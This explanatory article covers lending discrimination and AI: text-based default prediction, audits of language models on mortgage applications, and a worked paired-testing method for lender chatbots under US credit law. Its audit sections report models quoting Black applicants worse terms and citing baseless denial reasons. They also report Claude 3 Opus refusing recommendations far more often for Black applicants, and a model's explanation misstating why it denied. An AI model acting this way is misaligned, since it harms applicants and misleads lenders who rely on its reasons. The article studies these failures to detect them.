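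Requests for loans that borrowers later repaid were 4.8 times as likely to contain the word "reinvest", while requests for loans that ended in default were twice as likely to mention God. Defaulters also used simpler language but more words. They wrote more about hardship ("payday loan", "divorce"), explained their situation more, and used more pleading or polite phrases, such as "please help" and "hello".

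In the second study, *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) looked at how customers typed, among other traces they left online. They analysed 270,399 purchases from a German furniture website that ships goods before customers pay, so each order is in effect a short-term loan. Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. About 1% of customers mistyped their email address, and 5.1% of them defaulted, compared with 0.9% overall. Part of that last difference may arise because the shop sent its first payment reminder only by email, so customers who mistyped their address may not have received it.

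Both teams used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well their models predicted default. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid, so guessing scores 50%.

| Information in the model | Prosper loans | German furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional credit information | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| Only the text, or only the digital traces | 66.7% | 69.6% |
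| Both | About 72.6% | 73.6% |

The conventional information for Prosper included demographic details and the loan's interest rate, while for the German shop it was a credit bureau score. The shop's digital traces also included the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, so the 69.6% reflects more than how customers typed.

Even a two-point gain can be worth money. Netzer and colleagues used each Prosper model to pick the 1,000 most promising loans and imagined investing $1,000 in each loan. The loans chosen by the model with text would have earned $57,571 more on the $1 million.

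These signals were also useful where conventional information was weakest. Text improved the Prosper predictions most for borrowers with low credit grades, and the German shop's digital traces worked about as well for customers without a credit score as for those with one. The best argument for allowing such signals is that they could help lenders find reliable borrowers whom a conventional score would miss.

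### Why prediction is not enough

A feature can predict default without having anything to do with an applicant's ability to pay. Suppose that 10% of applicants with low savings default, compared with 4% of other applicants, whatever dialect they write in. Suppose also that 60% of applicants who write in African American English (AAE) have low savings, compared with 30% of those who write in Standard American English (SAE). Overall, 7.6% of AAE writers would then default, compared with 5.8% of SAE writers.

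Dialect predicts default in this example, but only because the lender hasn't looked at savings. If the lender scored applicants on dialect and rejected anyone with a predicted default rate above 7%, it would reject every AAE writer, including the 40% whose true risk is 4%. It would also accept SAE writers whose true risk is 10%. Finland's discrimination tribunal objected to a similar practice when a lender judged a man by how other people paid their debts.

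The lender could ask about savings instead. It would then reject 60% of AAE writers and 30% of SAE writers, and the default rate among those it accepted would fall from 5.8% to 4%. The gap in rejection rates would shrink, but some of it would remain because the groups differ in savings. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative, a different practice that serves the lender's purpose with less harm to a protected group.

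Real alternatives usually involve some loss of accuracy. If Prosper's lenders had ignored the text, they would have lost about two points of AUC, and the 1994 policy statement on lending discrimination gives no figure for how much accuracy a lender must give up. But a lender has options between using all of the text and using none. If "payday loan" is a useful warning, the lender can ask every applicant about payday loans. It can also remove features such as spelling or capital letters, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy falls and how much the gap between groups narrows. A lender that has never tried this will find it hard to show that it needs those features.

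The lender's evidence must also come from its own kind of business, because a hypothetical justification isn't enough. Prosper's borrowers in 2007 defaulted unusually often, and their writing may also be a poor guide to how borrowers write today. Netzer and colleagues thought borrowers would find it hard to change their pronouns and tenses, which people choose largely without thinking, but a chatbot can now change them in seconds. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* uses ChatGPT to rewrite old Prosper descriptions and examines how this could affect online lending.

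Necessity is a defence only to disparate impact claims, which plaintiffs can still bring under the Fair Housing Act. It does not excuse disparate treatment, so a lender may not use race, or a deliberate substitute for it, to set an interest rate, even if that factor predicts default.

Some of the Prosper words are closely tied to prohibited bases. "God bless" may reveal religion, and "divorce" reveals marital status. The link to race is harder to see. Netzer and colleagues had people judge each borrower's race, age and sex from profile pictures, where they could, and included those judgments in the model. The text improved predictions even after accounting for these traits, at least as far as the pictures revealed them. A lender has to leave race out of its model, so the words could pick up some of the effect that the researchers attributed to race.

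American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* raises the same risk, that a phrase may predict default and also be more common in one ethnic group. Netzer told the newspaper that it was not yet settled whether using such data was ethical and legal. Berg and colleagues expected regulators to check whether digital traces act as proxies for traits that lenders may not legally consider. They found that the traces predicted default about equally well for men and women, but did not report a test by ethnicity.

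### Mortgage applications with a stated race

These statistical models at least learned from loans that people had repaid or failed to repay. A general language model has had no such training. If it marks down an applicant for her wording or her race, the lender can't assume that the lower rating is related to repayment.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) reports an experiment on how language models respond to race in mortgage applications. The researchers took 1,000 real applications from the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records omit credit scores, so they made three versions of each application, with invented scores of 640, 715 and 790. They labelled the applicant in each version once as Black and once as white, which made 6,000 applications, and asked GPT-4 Turbo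 whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

They then repeated the experiment with names or cities instead of a stated race, and with two instructions against bias. The table shows how Black applicants fared compared with otherwise identical white applicants.

| Signal and instruction | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
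| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with the state's largest or smallest Black share | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |
| Stated race, with "use no bias" | No significant difference | 0.14 points higher |
| Stated race, with an order to obey fair lending laws | About 2.5 points lower | About 0.25 points higher |

For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that applicants' observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in real lenders' denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Unobserved risk factors explained at least part of the rest.

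The gap was widest for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 13.3 percentage points less often and suggested an interest rate 0.47 percentage points higher, which would add about $35,700 in interest over the life of an average 30-year loan. Bowen and colleagues calculate that being Black reduced an applicant's chance of approval as much as losing 120 points of credit score, and raised the suggested interest rate as much as losing about 30 points. The approval figure is so large partly because credit scores had a weak effect on approval, as in the email experiment with mortgage originators.

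Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more, and one small Llama model approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly every application from a white applicant but to only 74% of those from Black applicants, often responding that it did not feel comfortable making a recommendation. A lender that processed applications only from white customers would clearly be discriminating, even if it did so out of caution.

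Bowen and colleagues also asked whether the higher rates could reflect a real difference in risk. Using 1,000 actual loans with known credit scores, they found no significant difference in late payment between Black and white borrowers. GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and down payments when the prompt included race, but there was no significant gap when it didn't. They conclude that the model's use of race does not fit with maximising profit.

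The evidence is too imprecise to show whether race predicts late payment. The 95% confidence interval runs from a late-payment rate about 7 percentage points lower among Black borrowers to one 9 points higher, a wide range given that only about 10% of all borrowers paid late. The lender could not legally use race even if it did predict late payment.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and other experiments have found gaps in the opposite direction. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the prompt said only that a Black or white man with a given credit score had walked into a bank. At scores below 600, the model was more confident about approving the Black applicant. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports the finding in its title from prompts that included an application for a $10,000 consumer loan. ECOA protects white applicants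 too, so a lender can't assume that a gap against them is legally safe. The lender also can't use someone else's test to predict which group its own model will favour.

### The same applicant in two neighbourhoods

Lenders rarely give software an applicant's race, but they know where the property is. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the racial make-up of a neighbourhood affects a model's decision. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had turned down in 2023. The homes were in five states, in areas that were mainly Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% Asian. For each application, they made a second version with the same income, debts and loan but a mainly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area.

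Four small open-weight models decided whether to approve each version and, when they denied one, chose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government. The researchers repeated the test with anti-bias instructions, including one to ignore neighbourhood demographics and another to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority-neighbourhood version, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

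| Model | No added instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a white one. A third instruction, which told the model to be fair and comply with ECOA, raised Qwen's average gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

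Agarwal and colleagues call the neighbourhood a proxy for race, but the prompt explicitly stated the percentage of residents who belonged to minorities. A real lender could leave that number out, and the result doesn't show what the models would have inferred from an address. The neighbourhood's income could also differ slightly between the two versions, although the researchers matched it closely. The prompt contained no credit score, savings or employment history, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file.

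Even so, the findings would worry a lender that used such a prompt. The 1994 policy statement also forbids lenders to discriminate because of the race of people who live near the property.

Anti-bias instructions had different results in the two mortgage audits. "Use no bias" removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap, but none of the instructions in the neighbourhood audit worked for all four models. The smaller models may follow instructions less well, and Agarwal and colleagues did not use the message format that developers had trained the models on, which could have made the instructions less effective. A lender can reasonably try such an instruction but has to measure the result on its own system.

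### Unequal reasons for the same denial

Mistral-7B's decisions looked almost fair, but its explanations differed by neighbourhood. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the version with a white neighbourhood. It cited "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the versions with a white neighbourhood.

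An applicant who is told that her debts are too high can pay some off or correct a mistake, but the reason "Other" gives her nothing to fix or dispute. The ECOA instruction made this problem worse for Qwen2.5-7B. With the instruction, the model cited "Other" in 68.1% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, compared with 41.7% for the white versions, and gave fewer specific reasons for the Black neighbourhoods.

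Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for 52.6% of the denied applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and for 45.9% of the white versions, although the prompt contained no information about credit history. The difference between the two figures suggests bias, but the model should not have cited credit history for either group.

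The models' reasons also had little in common with those of the lenders who had originally denied the loans. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of shared reasons by the number of different reasons in the two lists combined. If the lender's only reason was debt and the model's reasons were debt and collateral, the score would be 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

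### Could "the way you wrote" be a reason for denial?

When a lender denies an application, Regulation B entitles the applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The lender may not just say that she failed to meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must include every principal reason, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness.

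By that logic, "you typed your name in lower case" could be a valid reason, and the lender would have to give it if it was one of the main reasons. "Quality of your application" would probably be too vague. But the notice only has to be accurate and specific, and sending it does not make the decision lawful. If a lender told an AAE writer that it had denied her loan for "non-standard grammar", she would have written proof that her wording affected the decision, and would only have to connect the wording to race. Few lenders would want to send that letter, which is a good practical reason not to score grammar.

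A lender that uses a language model may not know that an applicant's wording was a reason for the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on loan applications that differed in style. In one example, an applicant asked for $73,937 for a holiday. The model rejected the casual version, calling the holiday "a significant red flag", but approved the formal version, saying the applicant's finances outweighed that concern. A lender that copied the model's explanation into its rejection letter would tell the casual writer that the purpose of the loan was the problem, even though the model had approved a formal request for the same purpose.

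The formal version also described the holiday as "much-needed" and mentioned the applicant's family, so the two versions differed in content as well as style. But the comparison shows how a lender could check a model's stated reason for a denial. The lender could reword the applicant's text in several ways without changing any facts, then run each version. If standard grammar regularly turned the denial into an approval, grammar was a reason for the denial, whether or not it appeared in the model's explanation. A single reversal would prove little, since paraphrasing alone changes some decisions.

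A borrower who only asks a chatbot about refinancing would normally receive no statement of reasons, because the lender has not denied anything.

### Dialect in a loan file

None of the studies discussed here varied an applicant's dialect in a loan file. The two mortgage audits used lists of figures with no text written by applicants, and neither study of real repayment looked at dialect.

The closest evidence is another test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which compared loan applications in flawless English with the same applications containing errors. Across 2,191 comparisons, Gemma 3 12B approved roughly 3.5 more applications in every 100 when the English was flawless. Only 1% of its explanations mentioned language quality. In one pair, both explanations included the low credit score of 584, but the model approved one application and rejected the other.

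Dialect is different from errors, so the gap for AAE could be larger or smaller than the gap for errors. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) gives some reason to expect a gap. All 19 models rated AAE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable, though the hireability gap was statistically significant in only 14. A loan officer might care about education and employment prospects. However, the models were labelling short texts and had no income or credit score to weigh against that impression.

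Many loan applications contain no free text, so dialect could affect the decision only where software reads an applicant's own words, such as a description of the loan's purpose, a letter explaining a missed payment, or the transcript of a conversation with the lender's chatbot. To prevent this, a lender can have one program extract the facts from such text and pass only those facts to the program that decides. The lender would then have to check that the first program extracts facts equally well from AAE and SAE, because if it misread "they be charging fees", the second program would receive the error as a fact.

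## How to test a lender's chatbot, with a worked example

To find out how a lender's chatbot treats customers who write in African American English (AAE), someone has to send that chatbot questions about loans and compare the answers. Experiments on other companies' models can't show how this one behaves. The lender, a regulator or a borrower's lawyer could all use much the same test.

### What counts as a worse answer

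The tester should record an outcome that matters in law, such as whether the chatbot invites the customer to apply, what interest rate it quotes, or whether it refers her to a member of staff. Differences in the length or friendliness of replies are easy to measure, but they are hard to present as a legal injury.

An invitation to apply is the simplest of these, because the 1994 policy statement on lending discrimination already covers unequal information about how to apply. Referrals are harder to interpret because they help a customer with a complicated question but delay one who only needed a link. Harvey and colleagues similarly note that declining to answer is bad service from a shop's chatbot but can be good service from a tutoring chatbot meant to let students find the answer.

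The tester then writes a grading rule, which might count a customer as "invited to apply" if the reply links to the application form or explains how to start. Graders should see the replies without the messages that prompted them, so they don't know which dialect the customer used. The tester should also choose only one main outcome, because checking 20 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold produces one false alarm on average, even if the chatbot treats everyone alike.

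### Messages from real speakers

Speakers of each dialect should write the messages, so that a gap can be evidence of bias against the speakers and not just against the text. Harvey and colleagues call this the gold standard and warn against asking a language model to write the dialect versions, because models exaggerate dialect features. A rule-based conversion program is a better substitute if native speakers check its output.

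An AAE speaker and a Standard American English (SAE) speaker could each write a message from the same card, which gives the facts of one scenario, such as the customer's income, debts, credit score and question. The card should list these in note form, because writers might copy full sentences.

Messages from different writers may differ in more than dialect, since one writer may be more polite or less careful about spelling. The tester could instead ask people who use both dialects to write both versions, much as John Baugh used different dialects on the telephone. That removes differences between writers, but the writers may exaggerate the dialects. Using both methods for part of the test would show whether the choice of method affects the results.

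Someone who didn't write the messages should then list the facts in each one. If the two lists differ, the writers revise the pair or the tester drops it before sending anything to the chatbot. A tester who drops pairs after reading the replies can influence the result, even without meaning to.

The fact-checkers also need testing, though one that catches planted errors can still miss subtle ones. Priest gave two checking models some complaints with deliberate changes of fact, and they caught 98% and 99% of them. But the same models barely agreed about accidental changes in the other complaints.

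### Repeats and a fixed plan

The tester sends each message in a new session, in random order, but keeps the two versions of a scenario close together so that an overnight update to the chatbot isn't mistaken for an effect of dialect. The tester should also send some messages twice, word for word, to measure how often the chatbot gives conflicting answers to the same message, as GPT-4o-mini did on some bank complaints.

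The tester should also send a few messages that change a relevant fact, such as the customer's income, to check that the chatbot responds to the facts at all.

Outsiders may have to type every message by hand. Harvey and colleagues tried a shortcut with Amazon's assistant by building a copy from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Amazon's. The copy and the original matched more than 90% of the time on whether a reply was unsure. But the copy had no access to product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to check whether answers were correct. A copy of a lender's chatbot could help a tester choose which questions to ask, but a court would want to know what the real chatbot told customers.

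Before sending the first message, the tester should write a dated document that sets out the number of pairs, the main outcome, the grading rule and the statistical analysis. Priest also recorded a digital fingerprint of the sample of new complaints before generating any rewrites, and disclosed every later change. An opposing expert will look for signs that the tester tried several analyses and kept the most favourable one, and a dated plan is the best defence against that charge.

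The plan should also set a limit below which a gap is too small to matter. Priest chose such limits only after seeing the main results, and so used them to describe the size of the gaps, not to decide whether they mattered.

### An invented example with 400 pairs

The figures in this example are invented. A tester writes 400 scenarios about refinancing a car loan, each with one SAE message and one AAE message, and records whether the lender's chatbot invites the customer to apply.

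| | AAE version invited | AAE version not invited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE version invited | 220 | 60 | 280 |
| SAE version not invited | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 256 | 144 | 400 |

The chatbot invites 280 of the 400 SAE customers (70%) and 256 of the 400 AAE customers (64%), so the group gap is 6 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 64 ÷ 70, or 0.914. The two versions get different results in 60 + 36 = 96 of the 400 pairs, so instability is 24%.

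The other 304 pairs got the same result in both dialects, so they give no sign of which dialect the chatbot favours. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 96 that differ. If dialect made no difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour AAE as SAE, like the toss of a coin. In 96 tosses, the average number of heads is 48, with a standard deviation of √96 ÷ 2, or 4.9. The 60 pairs that favoured SAE are 12 above the average, which is 2.45 standard deviations. Squaring that number gives McNemar's statistic, which is quicker to calculate directly:

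*(60 − 36)² ÷ (60 + 36) = 576 ÷ 96 = 6.0*

If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.014). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, so the chatbot probably favours SAE, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

If the tester had treated the 400 SAE messages and 400 AAE messages as unrelated groups instead of matched pairs, the same totals would have given a *p*-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

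### What noise can and can't explain

Suppose the tester also sends every SAE message a second time, unchanged. The two results differ in 80 of the 400 pairs. In 41 of them only the first message gets an invitation, and in 39 only the second does.

| Comparison | Pairs that differ | Split | McNemar's statistic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and AAE | 96 (24%) | 60 to 36 | 6.0 | 0.014 |
| The same SAE message twice | 80 (20%) | 41 to 39 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

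The lender could fairly say that most of the 96 disagreements would have happened anyway, since the chatbot's answers differ almost as often when the same message is repeated. But random variation should split the disagreements about evenly, as it did when the tester repeated the SAE messages, rather than favour SAE.

Dialect can cause the whole 6-point gap by shifting the odds in borderline cases, without making paired messages disagree more often, so subtracting 20% from 24% doesn't show that dialect accounts for only 4 points. Suppose the chatbot always invites the customer in 200 of the scenarios, never does so in 40, and decides the other 160 by chance, with a 50% chance of an invitation for an SAE message and 35% for an AAE message. On average, it would invite 280 SAE customers and 256 AAE customers, as in the example. SAE and AAE messages would get different results in 80 pairs, the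 same number as two identical SAE messages would. But 52 of those pairs would favor the SAE customer and 28 the AAE customer, and that difference of 24 is the whole 6-point gap.

### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs a tester needs depends on the gap to be detected (*g*) and the share of pairs expected to differ (*d*), both written as decimals:

*number of pairs = (1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − g²))² ÷ g²*

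The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test would detect a real gap of that size four times out of five.

| Gap to detect | Pairs expected to differ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 24% | About 520 |
| 0.5 points | 4% | About 12,600 |

The invented test was therefore somewhat too small. With 400 pairs, it had only about a 69% chance of detecting a true 6-point gap, so a lender that found no significant gap would have little reason to feel reassured.

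The second row resembles the complaint systems that Priest tested, whose largest gap on new complaints was about half a point. Few testers could pay people to write 12,600 pairs of messages. Priest dropped a plan to expand from 1,000 new complaints to 4,000 because the larger set could have confirmed only differences of less than one point between systems. A tester can use fewer scenarios by sending each message several times and comparing average invitation rates, but this requires a different test from McNemar's.

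Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 400 pairs came from 40 scenarios, each worded in ten ways. If the chatbot mishandles one question about negative equity, it may do so in all ten wordings, and the tester would count one problem ten times. If the results within each scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. McNemar's statistic would fall from 6.0 to about 2.1, with a *p*-value of 0.14.

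To allow for this, the tester can use a cluster bootstrap, as Priest did with complaints. A computer draws 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all ten pairs from each, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand draws, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is. Messages by the same writer can also resemble each other, so 400 scenarios written by four people would need similar caution.

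### The four-fifths rule

A lender might reply that a ratio of 0.914 passes the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from hiring guidelines that the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. The four agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Under the guidelines, a difference small enough to pass the 80% test can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A chatbot that leaves out the application link resembles the second case. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance.

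Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80% threshold to California guidance from 1972, and the choice had little to do with statistics. According to one account of the drafting, some participants wanted 70% and others 90%, and the officials who would enforce the guidance could not be expected to run statistical tests. The federal agencies later explained that the rule was a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies and was "not intended as a legal definition". At the time, the EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year to sort through.

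Watkins and Chen say courts give more weight to significance tests, and they cite a case in which passing the four-fifths rule was not enough to defeat a claim. Regulation B doesn't mention the rule. But popular fairness software calculates the ratio and labels it "disparate impact", so a lender could mistake the score for a legal conclusion.

The ratio also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The invitation rates in the invented example, 70% and 64%, give 0.914, but rates of 20% and 14%, also 6 points apart, give 0.70 and fail. Counting the customers who weren't invited makes the example's result look worse, because AAE writers go uninvited 1.2 times as often as SAE writers.

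The 0.914 ratio compares dialects, whereas the rule compares racial or other protected groups. Suppose, as in the earlier 100-pair example, that 30% of Black customers and 2% of the others write in AAE, and that the chatbot otherwise treats everyone alike. The ratio between those two groups would then be 0.976. The rule is a reasonable way to decide which of many hiring tests to investigate first, but a poor way to clear a chatbot of discrimination.

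The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that they were unconstitutional, in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It mainly criticized the studies that employers must carry out to justify their selection methods, and didn't discuss the 80% figure. According to Ogletree, a law firm, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind parts of the guidelines. The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

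### What the result could prove

A paired test is less likely to prove overt discrimination than any other kind, because a reply would have to mention race or reveal an instruction about it.

If the chatbot answers the paired messages differently, that is a starting point for a disparate treatment claim, but it doesn't show that race was the reason. To rule out a reaction to non-standard English in general, the tester should also send each message in Appalachian English and in Standard American English with typing errors.

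Even the Justice Department's opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. It cites *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), an employment case in which the Supreme Court considered statistics together with workers' accounts of how the company had treated them. A borrower's lawyer could similarly combine the 400 pairs with real customers' experiences, which would also help with standing.

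An average gap is weak evidence about any one customer. In the example, 144 AAE messages and 120 SAE messages got no invitation. If writing in AAE never helps a customer, dialect explains 24 of the 144 AAE failures, or one in six. A borrower who has to show that she probably would have been invited if she had written in SAE needs stronger evidence. She could have her own message and an SAE version sent 100 times each. If the chatbot invited her 20 times in AAE and 80 times in SAE, dialect would explain at least three-quarters of her AAE failures.

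For disparate impact, a paired test is a good way to identify the practice that causes the disparity, because the chatbot and the customers' finances are the same throughout. The plaintiff would still need evidence of how many customers in each racial group write in AAE. Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, so the evidence would be most useful in a mortgage case under the Fair Housing Act.

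The lender could also test a remedy by changing the chatbot's instructions and rerunning the same 400 pairs. If the gap disappeared and the answers stayed as accurate, the plaintiff would have the less discriminatory alternative that a disparate-impact claim requires. If the lender then refused to make the change, it would also have a weaker defense against a claim of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that rejecting an equally effective alternative with no downside can support an inference that the stated reason is a pretext. It says that inference doesn't follow if the alternative costs more or works less well.

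### What the lender's logs could add

A tester outside the company sees only messages and replies. The lender's logs could show which model and instructions produced each reply, whether the system looked up the right loan, and whether it recorded a guess about the customer's race. They could also show whether customers who got no invitation applied anyway, which would help a court judge how much harm the chatbot did.

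Logs would make the test more realistic too. A researcher could take real AAE messages, remove personal details, and have people who use both dialects write SAE versions. Sending both versions to the chatbot would test how it responds to the dialect as customers type it, at its natural frequency.

Comparing past conversations is less reliable, because customers who write in AAE may also have different finances or ask different questions. The logs are also unlikely to include customers' race, since Regulation B generally bars car lenders from asking about it. An analyst could estimate race from names and addresses, but some estimates would be wrong.

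Under the 1978 hiring guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection methods affect each group, and agencies may draw an adverse inference in some cases where an employer hasn't. Lenders have no equivalent duty for chatbot conversations. Regulation B requires them to keep applications for 25 months, but that rule may not cover the conversations that matter most here, which are the ones that never become applications.

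ECOA offers some protection to a lender worried that testing will create evidence against it. The lender can keep the results of a voluntary self-test confidential if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation it finds. Under Regulation B, this privilege covers tests that create new information, such as replies to paired messages, but not information already in the lender's records. A lender that studies only its old logs therefore gets less legal protection than one that runs a paired test, as well as weaker evidence.

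## US credit law after the 2026 change to Regulation B

Until July 2026, a borrower could use a paired test like the one above to argue under Regulation B either that the lender had treated her differently because of race or that its chatbot put Black customers at an unjustified disadvantage. On 22 April, the CFPB published a rule that removed the second argument when it took effect on 21 July. The Bureau had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

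The rule states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. This replaced a sentence from 1977 stating that Congress had meant such a test to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The Bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

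The car loan example is more complicated because Congress left the ECOA rules for many car dealers to the Federal Reserve, which has its own Regulation B. The CFPB had no power to amend that version, and the FTC's 2026 policy statement cites the same effects-test sentence in it. A dealer whose chatbot arranges loans may therefore come under the old wording, while a bank that refinances them comes under the new one. The difference may not matter much in court, because judges decide for themselves what the Act means.

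### The dispute over what ECOA covers

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race or another listed trait. Both sides in the dispute start from *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act. In that case, a Dallas group that helped low-income families find homes accused a Texas agency of approving too much subsidised housing in mainly Black inner-city areas and too little in mainly white suburbs.

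The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Justice Kennedy wrote that a law allows them when its wording refers to the results of people's actions as well as their state of mind, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The Court read "otherwise make unavailable" as referring to results.

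The CFPB found no comparable phrase in ECOA, but its critics have a good reply from the same decision. The Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which doesn't contain the phrase either and whose ban on discriminating in loan terms looks much like ECOA's.

The Bureau answered that the home-loan section should be read with the rest of the Fair Housing Act. The neighbouring section contains the phrase about results, and the home-loan section lets appraisers consider factors other than race. That exemption would be unnecessary if the law covered only decisions based on race. ECOA's exemptions are different. One, for example, lets a lender ask about marital status to find out what rights it would have against the borrower, and lenders would need that exemption even if ECOA covered only disparate treatment. This distinction is sound, but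 the Supreme Court explained its ruling on home loans so little that a judge could reasonably reject the distinction.

Critics also point to ECOA's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. A simpler answer is that a lender can accidentally break ECOA's procedural rules, for instance by sending a rejection notice late.

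The legislative history helps the critics more. In 1976 a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and it named the Supreme Court's main disparate-impact case on employment as a guide. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejects this evidence in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion it wrote for the FTC. It argues that the report can't show what Congress meant, because Congress had enacted the ban on discrimination two years earlier.

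That argument is weak for claims of race discrimination. The 1974 Act covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race in 1976, when it re-enacted the whole Act. The report therefore comes from the same Congress that added the ban on race discrimination. The lawyers' other objection, that a committee report is not law, is stronger.

The CFPB lists two federal appeals courts that found disparate-impact liability under ECOA with little analysis and two that assumed it existed, but the Office of Legal Counsel says no appeals court has squarely decided the point. They disagree mainly about *Miller v. American Express* (1982), in which the company had cancelled a woman's card when her husband died. The Ninth Circuit wrote that she did not have to show a specific intent to discriminate, but it based its decision on a breach of Regulation B, not on statistics about widows.

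In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumers' lawyers, the National Consumer Law Center finds it hard to believe that regulators and judges misread the Act for 50 years. But courts now give long practice less weight than they used to. In 2018, when courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, the Office of Legal Counsel informally advised the CFPB that the disparate-impact reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so judges now look for the best reading of a law and owe no deference to the new Regulation B either.

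The government has the better argument on ECOA's text, and the current Supreme Court gives statutory text the most weight. A borrower who brings a disparate-impact claim under ECOA may win in a lower court but would probably lose if the case reached the Supreme Court.

The Bureau also gave policy reasons. It worried that fear of disparate-impact claims would push lenders to consider race when setting policies and discourage them from trying new methods that could widen access to credit. It also said such claims could burden companies that develop or use AI. Critics saw AI as a reason to keep these claims, because it is especially hard to prove that anyone intended what a complex model does. The Bureau ultimately answered that policy concerns can't override the statute.

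### What the agencies and the courts have done since

Federal agencies normally treat opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel as binding, but courts don't. The ECOA opinion came out on 12 June 2026, three days after the office's opinion against the federal hiring guidelines. When the FTC gave up disparate-impact claims, it also said it would not bring any discrimination claims under its general power over unfair business practices. That rules out federal action for people like the shoppers who ask Amazon's assistant a question in AAE, because ECOA does not cover shopping.

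The FTC says it will still check neutral policies for hidden discriminatory motives, but its recent record suggests such cases will be hard to bring. The agency dropped an ECOA count against Asbury, a group of car dealers, because it had no evidence of disparate treatment.

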